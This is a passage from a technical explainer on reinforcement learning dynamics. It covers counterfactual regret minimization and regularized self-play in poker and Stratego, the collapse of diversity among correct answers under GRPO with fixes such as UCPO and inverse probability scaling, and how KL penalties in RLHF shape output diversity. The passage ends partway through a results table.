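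Suppose the bettor bluffs half the time with a queen and the caller always calls. Bluffing earns −1, checking earns 0 and the mix averages −0.5, so the regrets are −0.5 for bluffing and 0.5 for checking. The chance of having a queen is 1/2, so CFR subtracts 0.25 from bluffing's total and adds 0.25 to checking's. If the totals later reach 3 for bluffing and 1 for checking, the bettor bluffs 75% of the time with a queen in the next round.

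This procedure shrinks each player's average regret over the whole game toward zero. Once this regret is small, neither player could have done much better by using one fixed strategy against the other's average play, which is almost the definition of an equilibrium. As with fictitious play, the guarantee applies to the average strategy, and the latest strategy may keep changing.

Rudolph and colleagues ran both methods for 512 rounds on games with millions of distinguishable situations. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players can't see each other's marks. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. The table lists exploitability, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Discounted CFR is a variant that gives less weight to early rounds.

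| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |

In ordinary 3×3 Dark Hex, where a deterministic strategy wins, both methods had an exploitability below one in a million after the same number of rounds.

CFR and its successors led to the main advances in computer poker. Fan and Farina write that one variant solved a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, and that the later programs Libratus and DeepStack beat professionals at the no-limit form. These methods become impractical when the game has much more hidden information. A Texas hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible hands, while the board game Stratego has more than 10³³ possible piece arrangements, according to Sokota and colleagues.

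### Penalties that stop the cycle

A different cure changes the learning rule so that the latest policy settles down by itself. *Magnetic mirror descent* does this by adding two penalties to the expected reward. If q(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's current policy, the new policy is the π that maximizes

Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/ρ(a)] measures how far π departs from ρ, and it is zero when the two are the same. The first penalty pulls the policy toward a fixed reference policy ρ, the "magnet", with strength α. If ρ gives every action the same probability, this has the same effect as a bonus for entropy. The second penalty keeps the new policy close to the current one, πₜ, and η is the step size. (A later section covers the use of a similar penalty in training language models.)

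For two actions and an even reference policy, the solution is

new log-odds = (old log-odds + η × reward gap) / (1 + αη).

With α = 0, this is the multiplicative update that spirals outward in the poker game. A positive α shrinks the log-odds at every step, which pulls the probabilities back toward one half. With α = 0.1 and η = 1, each update near the equilibrium multiplies the players' distance from it by about 0.94 instead of 1.03, so they spiral inward and stop cycling.

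A weaker penalty requires smaller steps. In this game, α = 0.1 stops the spiral near the equilibrium for step sizes up to about 3.8, but α = 0.01 does so only up to about 0.32.

A stronger penalty can also shift play away from the equilibrium. When the bet equals the pot, the equilibrium probabilities are one half, so pulling toward one half does no harm. With a bet of 2, the bettor should bluff with 66.7% of queens and the caller should call 33.3% of the time. If each player maximizes average winnings minus a penalty with α = 0.1, they settle at about 61% and 30%. With α = 0.01, they settle at 66.2% and 32.9%. Training can therefore start with a strong penalty and large steps, then reduce both to approach the true equilibrium.

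DeepMind (2022) used a related method for DeepNash, a program that learned Stratego through self-play. Its algorithm, Regularized Nash Dynamics, penalizes departures from a reference policy until the policy converges, then makes the result the new reference and repeats. Updating the reference removes the bias that a fixed one would leave. DeepMind reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, and argued that play close to an equilibrium is very hard to exploit.

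Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, prove that a policy gradient method with such penalties, used in self-play, approaches an equilibrium of the game with the penalties included. "Best-iterate" means that the best policy found during training gets arbitrarily close to that equilibrium, but the last one may not.

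### How well ordinary policy gradients do

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games with hidden information and found that none of the four more specialized algorithms did better than the three general-purpose policy gradient methods. The general-purpose methods were magnetic mirror descent, the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and a variant of PPO. The specialized algorithms included the method behind DeepNash. The comparison used 7,000 training runs, and the games were small enough to compute exploitability exactly. For years, many researchers had assumed that hidden information required special algorithms based on fictitious play or CFR.

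The three successful methods limit the size of each update and include a term that keeps the policy random. These features stop the cycle, so the result doesn't show that plain reward maximization works. The strength of the randomness term, called the entropy weight, mattered a great deal. Average exploitability was lowest with weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01. Earlier comparisons may have underrated PPO by using settings suited to single-agent problems, where there is less need to keep the policy random.

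Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their result has limits. Four of their five games are similar to each other, they tested only one version of each specialized approach, and each run lasted 10 million steps. Other versions or longer training could change the ranking.

Fan and Farina identified another way single-agent methods fit games poorly. PPO evaluates an action partly by what happens afterwards, including later actions chosen at random. The resulting noise tends to fade in single-agent training as the policy settles on its best actions, but it remains in games that call for mixing because the policy stays random. In matching pennies, for example, showing heads against an opponent who mixes evenly is worth 0 on average, but each attempt yields 1 or −1. Their method, VRPO, replaces the later action the policy happened to choose with an average over all the actions it could have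 chosen.

VRPO was at least 15% less exploitable than carefully tuned alternatives in three mid-sized games. It also played a million hands of two-player Texas hold'em without betting limits against Slumbot, a strong poker program. It won an average of 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who always folds would lose 750 thousandths per hand. Fan and Farina don't consider VRPO's win decisive, but unlike the best-known poker programs, VRPO doesn't search ahead during play.

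Similar training has also produced very strong players of larger games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used policy gradients to train a program for an online strategy game with hidden information, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The program played better with a moving average of its network's parameters than with the latest ones. Fictitious play averages strategies rather than parameters, but both methods reduce dependence on the most recent update.

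### Superhuman play in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights. A player who always used the same arrangement would soon reveal where the flag is, so good players vary their setups as well as their bluffs.

DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked games on Gravon, but Sokota and colleagues argue that this overstates its strength. Most serious players had already left the platform, and those who remained didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, which they could safely exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

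Their own program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program wouldn't adapt to him. Ataraxos chose a new setup at random for each game and drew its moves from a probability distribution. Its training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

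Ataraxos learned through self-play, with penalties that weakened and updates that shrank during training. Sokota and colleagues found that the program stayed too random to play well if the penalties weakened too slowly. If the penalties weakened too quickly, it improved fast at first, but then its entropy collapsed. After that, it learned little and was often easy to exploit.

The same problem appeared in the search that Ataraxos runs before each move. The program samples possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out its options against a copy of itself, and shifts probability toward the moves that do best. A penalty keeps the result close to the policy it learned in training. Search with this penalty raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength also used in chess, from 2095 to 2218, while search without it lowered the rating from 2095 to 1733. Sokota and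 colleagues explain that without the penalty, the search exploits peculiarities of the program's own network that other opponents don't share.

These match results show how strong Ataraxos is against people, but they don't measure its exploitability. Measuring that would require finding a best response, and the game is far too large to calculate one exactly. KataGo was also superhuman when a program trained specifically to beat it found a weakness. Niemeijer seriously tried to find one in Ataraxos over 20 games, but an automated adversary could search much more extensively.

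## Training on checkable answers: how one correct solution crowds out the others

A language model solving a mathematics problem has no opponent who could exploit its predictability, so always writing the same correct solution is an optimal policy. But most problems can be solved in several ways, and an automatic checker usually accepts all of them. Under a *verifiable reward*, which is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, different correct solutions therefore often earn the same reward.

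The expected reward on one problem is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible answers y, where the reward R(y) is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. This sum is therefore the total probability of the correct answers, written Z. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy that gives only correct answers earns the maximum expected reward, whether it always uses one solution or spreads its probability evenly over all of them. Since the objective permits collapse onto one solution but doesn't favor it, whether collapse happens depends on how the model is trained.

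### How group-based training breaks the tie

A common training method for such problems is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a 1 or a 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
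4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If six of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Suppose four of the correct answers use method A, two use method B, and none uses a third valid method, C. The total advantage is 2.3 for method A's correct answers, 1.2 for method B's, and 0 for method C, which has none.

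In a simple softmax model where each method has its own score, the scores of A and B rise in proportion to these totals. The score of C does not change, so C becomes less likely relative to both. The next group will probably contain more answers that use A.

Lochab and colleagues show that this repeats. On average, a solution appears in proportion to its probability, so the total push training gives it is also proportional to its probability. The log-odds between two correct solutions therefore grow at a rate proportional to the gap between their probabilities, so they grow faster as the gap widens.

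Eventually the rarer solution stops appearing. In groups of eight sampled answers, a solution with probability 10% appears in 57% of groups, one with probability 1% in 8%, and one with probability 0.1% in fewer than 1%. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible, although softmax probabilities never reach zero, so a lucky sample could still make the solution more likely again. That may take longer than the training run.

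Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the probabilities of wrong answers even out during training, because the most common wrong answer receives the largest total penalty, while the probabilities of correct answers concentrate.

Even solutions that start out equally likely don't stay equally likely, because the groups are small. If six answers are correct and three methods are equally likely, each method appears exactly twice only 12% of the time. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene that gives no advantage becomes more or less common by chance until it disappears or spreads to the whole population. The fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so they are half as large in groups of 32 as in groups of eight.

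### An experiment with three correct outputs

Lochab and colleagues tested this explanation in a setting small enough to track every probability. Their policy chose among 20 outputs, three of which were correct, and each output had its own softmax score. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, five times from each of three starting points.

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Winner in five runs |
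|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial favorite every time |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial favorite every time |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output three times, the others once each |

The total probability of correct outputs stayed high in every case, so measuring accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the loss of diversity. The entropy among the correct outputs fell to about 16% of its maximum from the 4 : 2 : 1 start and 32% from the 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 start. If the other two correct outputs shared the remainder equally, the winner would have about 96% of the correct probability in the first case and 91% in the second.

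The effect of chance is clearest in the runs where all outputs started with equal probabilities. The outputs also had equal rewards, yet one came to dominate in every run, and it was not always the same one.

### Is collapse inevitable?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (by Sinha, Elango and Liu) makes a stronger claim. It argues that maximizing expected reward leads to collapse even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise. Its abstract says that the log-odds between two outcomes change in proportion to the difference in their rewards. That rule would leave tied answers alone, but the paper's theorem states a different one. As with the slot machines, plain policy gradient changes each score at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The advantage of a correct answer is 1 − Z (before GRPO's division by the standard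 deviation), so for two correct answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂,

d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = (1 − Z)(p₁ − p₂).

The leader does pull ahead, but the pull is proportional to the remaining error, 1 − Z, and fades as the model becomes accurate.

We can calculate exactly whether it fades soon enough to preserve the second answer. The two scores, θ₁ and θ₂, rise at rates (1 − Z)p₁ and (1 − Z)p₂. Since softmax probabilities are proportional to e^θ, the difference e^(−θ₂) − e^(−θ₁) stays constant, which is enough to solve the equations. The table shows the odds between two correct answers that start with probabilities of 30% and 20%, once the model reaches a given accuracy. One column is for a model whose errors are all the same wrong answer, and the other is for a model whose errors are spread evenly over a huge number of wrong answers.

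| Accuracy | Odds with one wrong answer | Odds with very many wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 99% | 4.8 to 1 | 83 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 13 to 1 | 830 to 1 |

The columns differ because training can remove a single wrong answer by lowering its score. When errors are spread over many wrong answers, each one is too rare to be penalized much. Training can then improve accuracy only by raising the scores of the correct answers, and the highest-scoring one rises fastest.

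In both columns the odds grow without limit as the error approaches zero. Collapse is therefore certain in this model, as long as the two answers don't start exactly equal and training never stops. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. This changes how fast the policy moves but not the path it follows. Late in training, the error falls as 1/t², so each tenfold reduction takes about three times as long as the one before. A training run that stops at 90% accuracy may leave the second answer with a substantial share.

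The result also depends on the parameterization, meaning how the policy's adjustable numbers determine its probabilities and how a training step is measured. As with the slot machines, natural policy gradient leaves the odds between tied answers unchanged. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, assume this kind of update and conclude that GRPO preserves the initial proportions of correct solutions, except for random drift. Rad and colleagues analyze the same algorithm with ordinary gradients on softmax scores and conclude that one correct solution crowds out the others. Both conclusions are consistent with giving every correct answer the same reward.

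So the objective only makes the correct solutions tie. The softmax scores create the systematic pull toward the most likely one, while sampling noise breaks exact ties and keeps rare solutions from being reinforced. With natural gradients, only the noise, of these three, can cause collapse.

Noise also fades at high accuracy. If all eight answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and GRPO makes no change. At 99% accuracy, this happens in 92% of groups. A faulty checker can sustain the noise. If it rejects 10% of correct answers at random, 57% of groups still contain a rejection even when the model is always right. If it rejects one method more often than another, the methods are no longer tied, because the one that passes more often has a higher expected reward.

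A real language model matches neither of these parameterizations. All its answers depend on the same weights, so making one solution more likely can also make similar solutions more likely, including solutions to other problems. This matters because real training rarely returns to the same problem hundreds of times. Lochab and colleagues trained language models on 10,000 problems for two passes with eight answers per problem in each pass, for a total of 16 answers to each problem. If one solution method comes to dominate during such a run, the preference for it must build up largely across problems. The three-output experiment confirms that the mechanism works, but doesn't measure how much of the lost diversity in language models the mechanism explains.

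### Other ways to train on correct solutions

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar compare GRPO with two other methods. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, has a model write solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. For two correct solutions a and b, the paper predicts that:

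- under STaR, the log-odds grow at the rate (pₐ − p_b)/Z, so the leader takes everything;
- under GRPO, the log-odds stay the same apart from noise;
- under DPO, the log-odds shrink toward zero, so the solutions become equally likely.

The contrast between STaR and GRPO seems to depend on how the paper models them. If STaR takes a small step after each fresh batch of correct solutions, its expected update follows the gradient of ln Z, by a calculation in Lochab and colleagues' paper. Plain policy gradient follows the gradient of Z, which points in the same direction because the gradient of ln Z is the gradient of Z divided by Z. On a single problem with the same parameterization, the two methods should therefore favor the leader equally by the time they reach a given accuracy.

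DPO's tendency to equalize probabilities doesn't guarantee a variety of methods either. Suppose one method can be written in ten ways and another in only one. If all 11 texts are equally likely, the first method gets about 91% of the probability. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add that noise can make the probabilities unequal in DPO too, leaving a few similar solutions with most of the probability.

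### Why an even spread protects against losing a solution

If all correct solutions earn the same reward, it isn't obvious why a policy should spread its probability evenly over them. One argument for an even spread uses an adversary. Suppose there are m correct solutions, and some change after training makes up to s of them stop working, where 1 ≤ s < m. For example, a software update might remove a library that some correct programs need. Lochab and colleagues ask which policy keeps the highest success rate when the adversary picks the most damaging change.

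The worst change removes the s most likely solutions. If the policy gives only correct answers, the average probability of all m solutions is 1/m, and the average of the s most likely can't be lower. The change therefore removes at least s/m of the probability, leaving at most 1 − s/m. The policy keeps exactly 1 − s/m only if the s most likely solutions are no more likely than average, so all m must be equally likely. A policy that sometimes gives wrong answers starts with less probability on correct solutions, so it keeps less than 1 − s/m. The uniform policy is therefore the only one with the best worst case.

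If a problem has four correct solutions and one stops working, a policy that uses all four equally still succeeds 75% of the time. A policy that uses one solution 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time succeeds only 30% of the time if its main solution fails, and a deterministic policy never succeeds if its only solution fails. The rescue team choosing between two valleys faced a similar problem, but randomizing sometimes sent it to the less promising valley. Here, every mixture of correct solutions still earns 1 if none of them fails.

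The argument assumes that any solution might be disabled. If one can't be, a policy that always uses it keeps a success rate of 100%, which is better than the uniform policy. The result also depends on whether "solution" means a method or a particular text, a distinction that matters for techniques meant to prevent collapse.

### Correcting the balance: UCPO

One way to spread the probability is to add a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy to the reward. This makes all correct answers equally likely at the optimum, but it also rewards variety among wrong answers. By the equilibrium formula in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's paper, each wrong answer is e^(−1/τ) times as likely as each correct one. This contradicts Lochab and colleagues' statement that a small enough bonus leaves no probability on wrong answers. With τ = 0.1, the ratio is about one in 22,000, but there may be far more than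 22,000 wrong texts for every correct one, in which case the wrong texts would together be more likely than the correct ones. In the three-output experiment, larger bonuses moved more probability to wrong outputs.

Lochab and colleagues instead propose Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), which encourages variety only among correct answers. Let q be the policy's distribution over correct answers, rescaled to sum to 1, and let u be the uniform distribution over them. UCPO maximizes

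ln Z − τ KL(u, q),

where KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, as in the penalties for self-play. The first term is highest when every answer is correct, and the second when the correct answers are equally likely. For any τ above zero, only the uniform policy achieves both.

In practice, UCPO keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives to correct answers but shifts some of it toward the less likely ones. Suppose a group contains three copies of a common solution and one of a solution that is a third as likely. GRPO gives 75% of the total advantage to the common solution. UCPO gives it 70% with τ = 0.2, the value used in the language-model experiments. In a model with a separate score for each solution, the common one would still become more likely relative to the other, but more slowly than under GRPO. Like GRPO, UCPO changes nothing when every answer in the group is correct.

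In the three-output experiment, UCPO kept the correct outputs close to equally likely, with larger values of τ preserving more of the diversity. Accuracy stayed near 100% throughout. Lochab and colleagues then trained three language models and tested them on five sets of competition mathematics. They measured pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, and pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 answers is correct. (A later section asks when pass@k is the right goal.)

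| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Single-answer accuracy (pass@1) fell by two points for the smallest model and changed little for the other two. The distilled 7B model's largest gain was 10 points, or three of 30 problems, on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition. For each model, UCPO's average pass@64 gain over the best of five other methods for preserving diversity was less than one point, although its pass@1 was higher than that method's.

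Pass@64 can rise because the model solves new problems, even if it still solves each one in a single way. Lochab and colleagues therefore measured the fraction of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that didn't appear in the other correct answers to the same problem. The average was 0.215 with UCPO, 0.182 with GRPO and 0.154 with an entropy bonus. This measure is more direct evidence of variety than pass@64, though two answers can use different expressions and still follow the same method.

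### Correcting the balance: inverse probability scaling

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Its algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates this probability from how often the outcome appears in the group of sampled answers. If outcome A appears four times in eight answers and outcome B twice, their frequencies are 0.5 and 0.25. With an original reward of 1, each A then receives 2 and each B receives 4, so both outcomes receive 8 in total. The rest of the GRPO update stays the same.

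With exact probabilities and without GRPO's normalization, the score of outcome i changes at the rate rᵢ − pᵢR, where rᵢ is its reward and R is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. The score stops changing when pᵢ = rᵢ/R. Outcomes with equal rewards therefore become equally likely, and the probability of outcomes with no reward falls to zero.

The paper describes this as correcting the objective, but the expected value of reward divided by probability is R for every policy. The method works because the algorithm treats the probability in the denominator as a constant when it calculates the update. The update is then the gradient of a different objective, Σ rᵢ ln pᵢ, which falls without limit as the probability of any rewarded outcome approaches zero.

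When rewards differ, this rule gives up some expected reward, unless the only rewards are 0 and 1. For the slot machines that pay 0.5 and 0.6, it would play the better one only 55% of the time and earn 0.555 per play instead of 0.6.

Sinha, Elango and Liu trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google, on three kinds of puzzles from the HypoSpace benchmark. The model had to find causal graphs that fit the results of interventions, block structures that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit observations. Each puzzle has a known, finite set of valid answers, so the researchers could measure what share the model found.

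| Puzzle | Valid answers found, GRPO | Valid answers found, IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These differences are much larger than UCPO's, but they come from small puzzles built to have many distinct answers. The results measure coverage, not the accuracy of individual answers, so they don't show whether the extra variety came with more mistakes. The method is also sensitive to its settings. The 43.9% for causal graphs was the best result among 15 combinations of group size and a lower limit on the estimated probability. The worst combination, which used groups of four, gave 17.6%.

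In a test on designing drug-like molecules, the reward combined predicted binding strength, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Within 10,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 different molecules that scored above 0.85, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method. Every counted molecule passed this threshold, so the added variety did not come from poor candidates.

Another experiment shows why the definition of an outcome matters. An agent on a grid could reach two equally rewarding destinations, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. When trained with GRPO, the agent ended up going to the first almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. A bonus for varied paths doesn't balance the destinations, because an agent that chose all 42 paths equally often would still reach the first destination 83% of the time. With IPS-GRPO, which treated destinations as the outcomes, the agent kept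 going to both, although it settled on a few paths to each.

For a mathematics problem, the natural outcome to count might be the final number, and since all correct answers share it, IPS-GRPO gives them equal rewards, as GRPO does. If the outcome is the full text, almost every answer in a group is unique, and correct answers again get equal rewards. To keep the model using different methods, someone has to group the answers by method before counting them.

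UCPO avoids counting by using the probability that the model assigns to each text, but that probability depends on wording and length as well as method. If two 1,000-token solutions have typical token probabilities of 0.91 and 0.90, the first text is about 63,000 times as likely as the second, even if both use the same method. Without an adjustment for length, UCPO's formula would treat the second as extremely rare and give it almost all of the redistributed advantage.

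## Training on a preference score: what a penalty for leaving the original model preserves

No automatic checker can determine whether a joke is funny or a condolence letter has the right tone. For requests like these, developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score highly.

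In the usual reward model, a gap of d between two scores means that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is therefore ln 4, or about 1.39. (A later section covers preferences that no single score can express.)

The score is only an estimate, and a model that maximizes it without restraint can drift into strange text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the *reference model*, which is the chat model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

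Σ π(y)R(y) − β KL(π, π_ref).

Here R(y) is the score of answer y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the same one used to pull the poker policies toward a fixed "magnet" during self-play.

### Why the best policy is now random

Consider the policy that multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of reward over β:

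G(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / C,

where C is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives R(y) = β ln[C·G(y)/π_ref(y)]. Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β ln C − β KL(π, G).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals G and negative otherwise, so G is the only optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof of a well-known result.

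G gives positive probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. The optimum is therefore stochastic, even though there is only one agent, it sees the whole prompt, and nobody is trying to exploit it. The slot machine argument doesn't apply because the penalty makes the objective nonlinear in the probabilities. The penalty's slope is infinite where an answer's probability reaches zero, so raising that probability slightly above zero always lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the expected reward.

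For the machines that pay 0.5 and 0.6, an even reference policy and β = 0.1 give odds of e to 1, so the best policy plays the better machine 73% of the time. Natural policy gradient reached the same 73% after 10 units of time with no penalty. In a one-step problem, running that method from the reference policy for t units of time gives exactly the optimum for β = 1/t, so stopping early works like a penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) defends using the formula for models trained without an explicit penalty, because such models start at the reference and rarely train to convergence.

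### Two good answers and one bad one

Dividing G for one answer by G for another removes C:

G(a)/G(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β).

Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. A scores 1.0, B scores 0.9, and C is useless and scores 0.

| Policy | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 to 1 |
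| Optimum, β = 1 | 66% | 30% | 4% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 84% | 16% | 0.0006% | 5.4 to 1 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 99.998% | 0.002% | almost 0 | 44,000 to 1 |

At β = 0.1, the bad answer has nearly disappeared, but the slightly worse one, B, is still common. Lowering β to 0.01 nearly eliminates B but raises the average score by less than 0.02.

By the same arithmetic, a small β can turn a majority preference among raters into near-unanimity in the model's outputs. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and the reference model gives both equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are 4 to 1 at β = 1, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1 they are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites Slocum and colleagues (2025) as showing that preference learning with a KL penalty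 can amplify dominant preferences in this way.

When the rarer of two answers has the higher score, β determines which one the optimal policy favors. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one answer scores 0.75 and another scores 1.0 but is about 6.7 times rarer under the reference model. The optimal policy gives them equal probability when β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13, and favors the higher-scoring answer only when β is smaller.

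If A and B score the same, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1 for every β. For the checkable answers of the previous section, the reward alone left all correct solutions tied, but even a tiny penalty makes one particular mixture optimal. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the *filtered model*, his term for the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among its correct answers unchanged.

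This doesn't require a very small β. If the reference model is right half the time, the optimal policy is right 90% of the time at β = 0.455, and at β = 0.1 it is wrong less than once in 20,000 answers. A weaker reference model needs a smaller β for the same accuracy. If it is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy reaches 90% at β = 0.23. In theory, a modest penalty allows high accuracy and keeps all the variety the reference model had among correct answers.

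### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

Researchers disagree about what this penalty preserves. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to put errors into solutions and another to detect them. They add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both models' objectives, partly to protect against *mode collapse*, in which a model concentrates on very few outputs. The penalty makes each objective strongly concave, meaning curved enough to have a single peak. Since the reference model gives every answer some probability, the policy at that peak does too.

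GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under the usual settings, the optimal policy is itself collapsed. At β = 0.001, which they call a common choice, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that are equally likely under the reference model makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When two answers have equal rewards, the penalty preserves their relative probabilities under the reference model. If one correct answer starts out 1,000 times rarer than another, it is still 1,000 times rarer at the optimum, and changing β doesn't help.

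Both sides can be right, because an answer can have positive probability and still be too rare for users to see. In the example, answer B appears about once in 44,000 responses at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.001 nobody would ever see it. The proof that no answer's probability reaches zero is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a useful amount of diversity.

The argument about equal rewards supports a narrower conclusion than the one about unequal rewards. It shows only that the objective preserves an imbalance already present in the reference model, such as odds of 2 to 1, without making it worse. So if a model's correct answers all earn the same reward but become less varied than they were in the reference model, the optimum can't be the reason.

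Some methods swap the two distributions in the penalty and use KL(π_ref, π), called forward KL. This penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of any answer that the reference model gives approaches zero, and many researchers expect it to preserve variety better. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. The 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that both versions of the penalty tend to concentrate the optimum on a single high-reward region.

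The difference between them can still be large. In the example with A, B and C, the forward version gives A-to-B odds of 4.7 to 1 at β = 0.1, 34 to 1 at 0.01 and about 330 to 1 at 0.001. Even at the smallest β, a sample of a thousand answers will probably include B a few times. Under the ordinary penalty, the odds at that β are about 5 × 10⁴³ to 1.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. Their method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), has three steps:

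1. Choose a threshold that counts as a good score.
2. Among the good answers in the current batch, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Give every good answer y the reward R(z) + β ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.

With β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.0, while B's reward rises from 0.9 to 1.07. The increase exactly offsets B's lower reference probability, so A and B each end up with a probability just under 50%. The average score under the original rewards is then 0.95, compared with 0.98 at the ordinary optimum. The adjustments are small when β is small. At β = 0.001, an answer 1,000 times rarer than the anchor gets only 0.007 more than the anchor.

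Like UCPO, MARA equalizes texts rather than ideas, so an idea with more phrasings still gets more probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 in a given format, with a reward of 1 for either number. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs across a range of β values ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both numbers about equally often.

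They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests, with another network's scores as the reward. The table compares MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, another standard training method. MARA here is RLOO with changed rewards. The score in the table comes from a reward model that was not used in training.

| Method | Score | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
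| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
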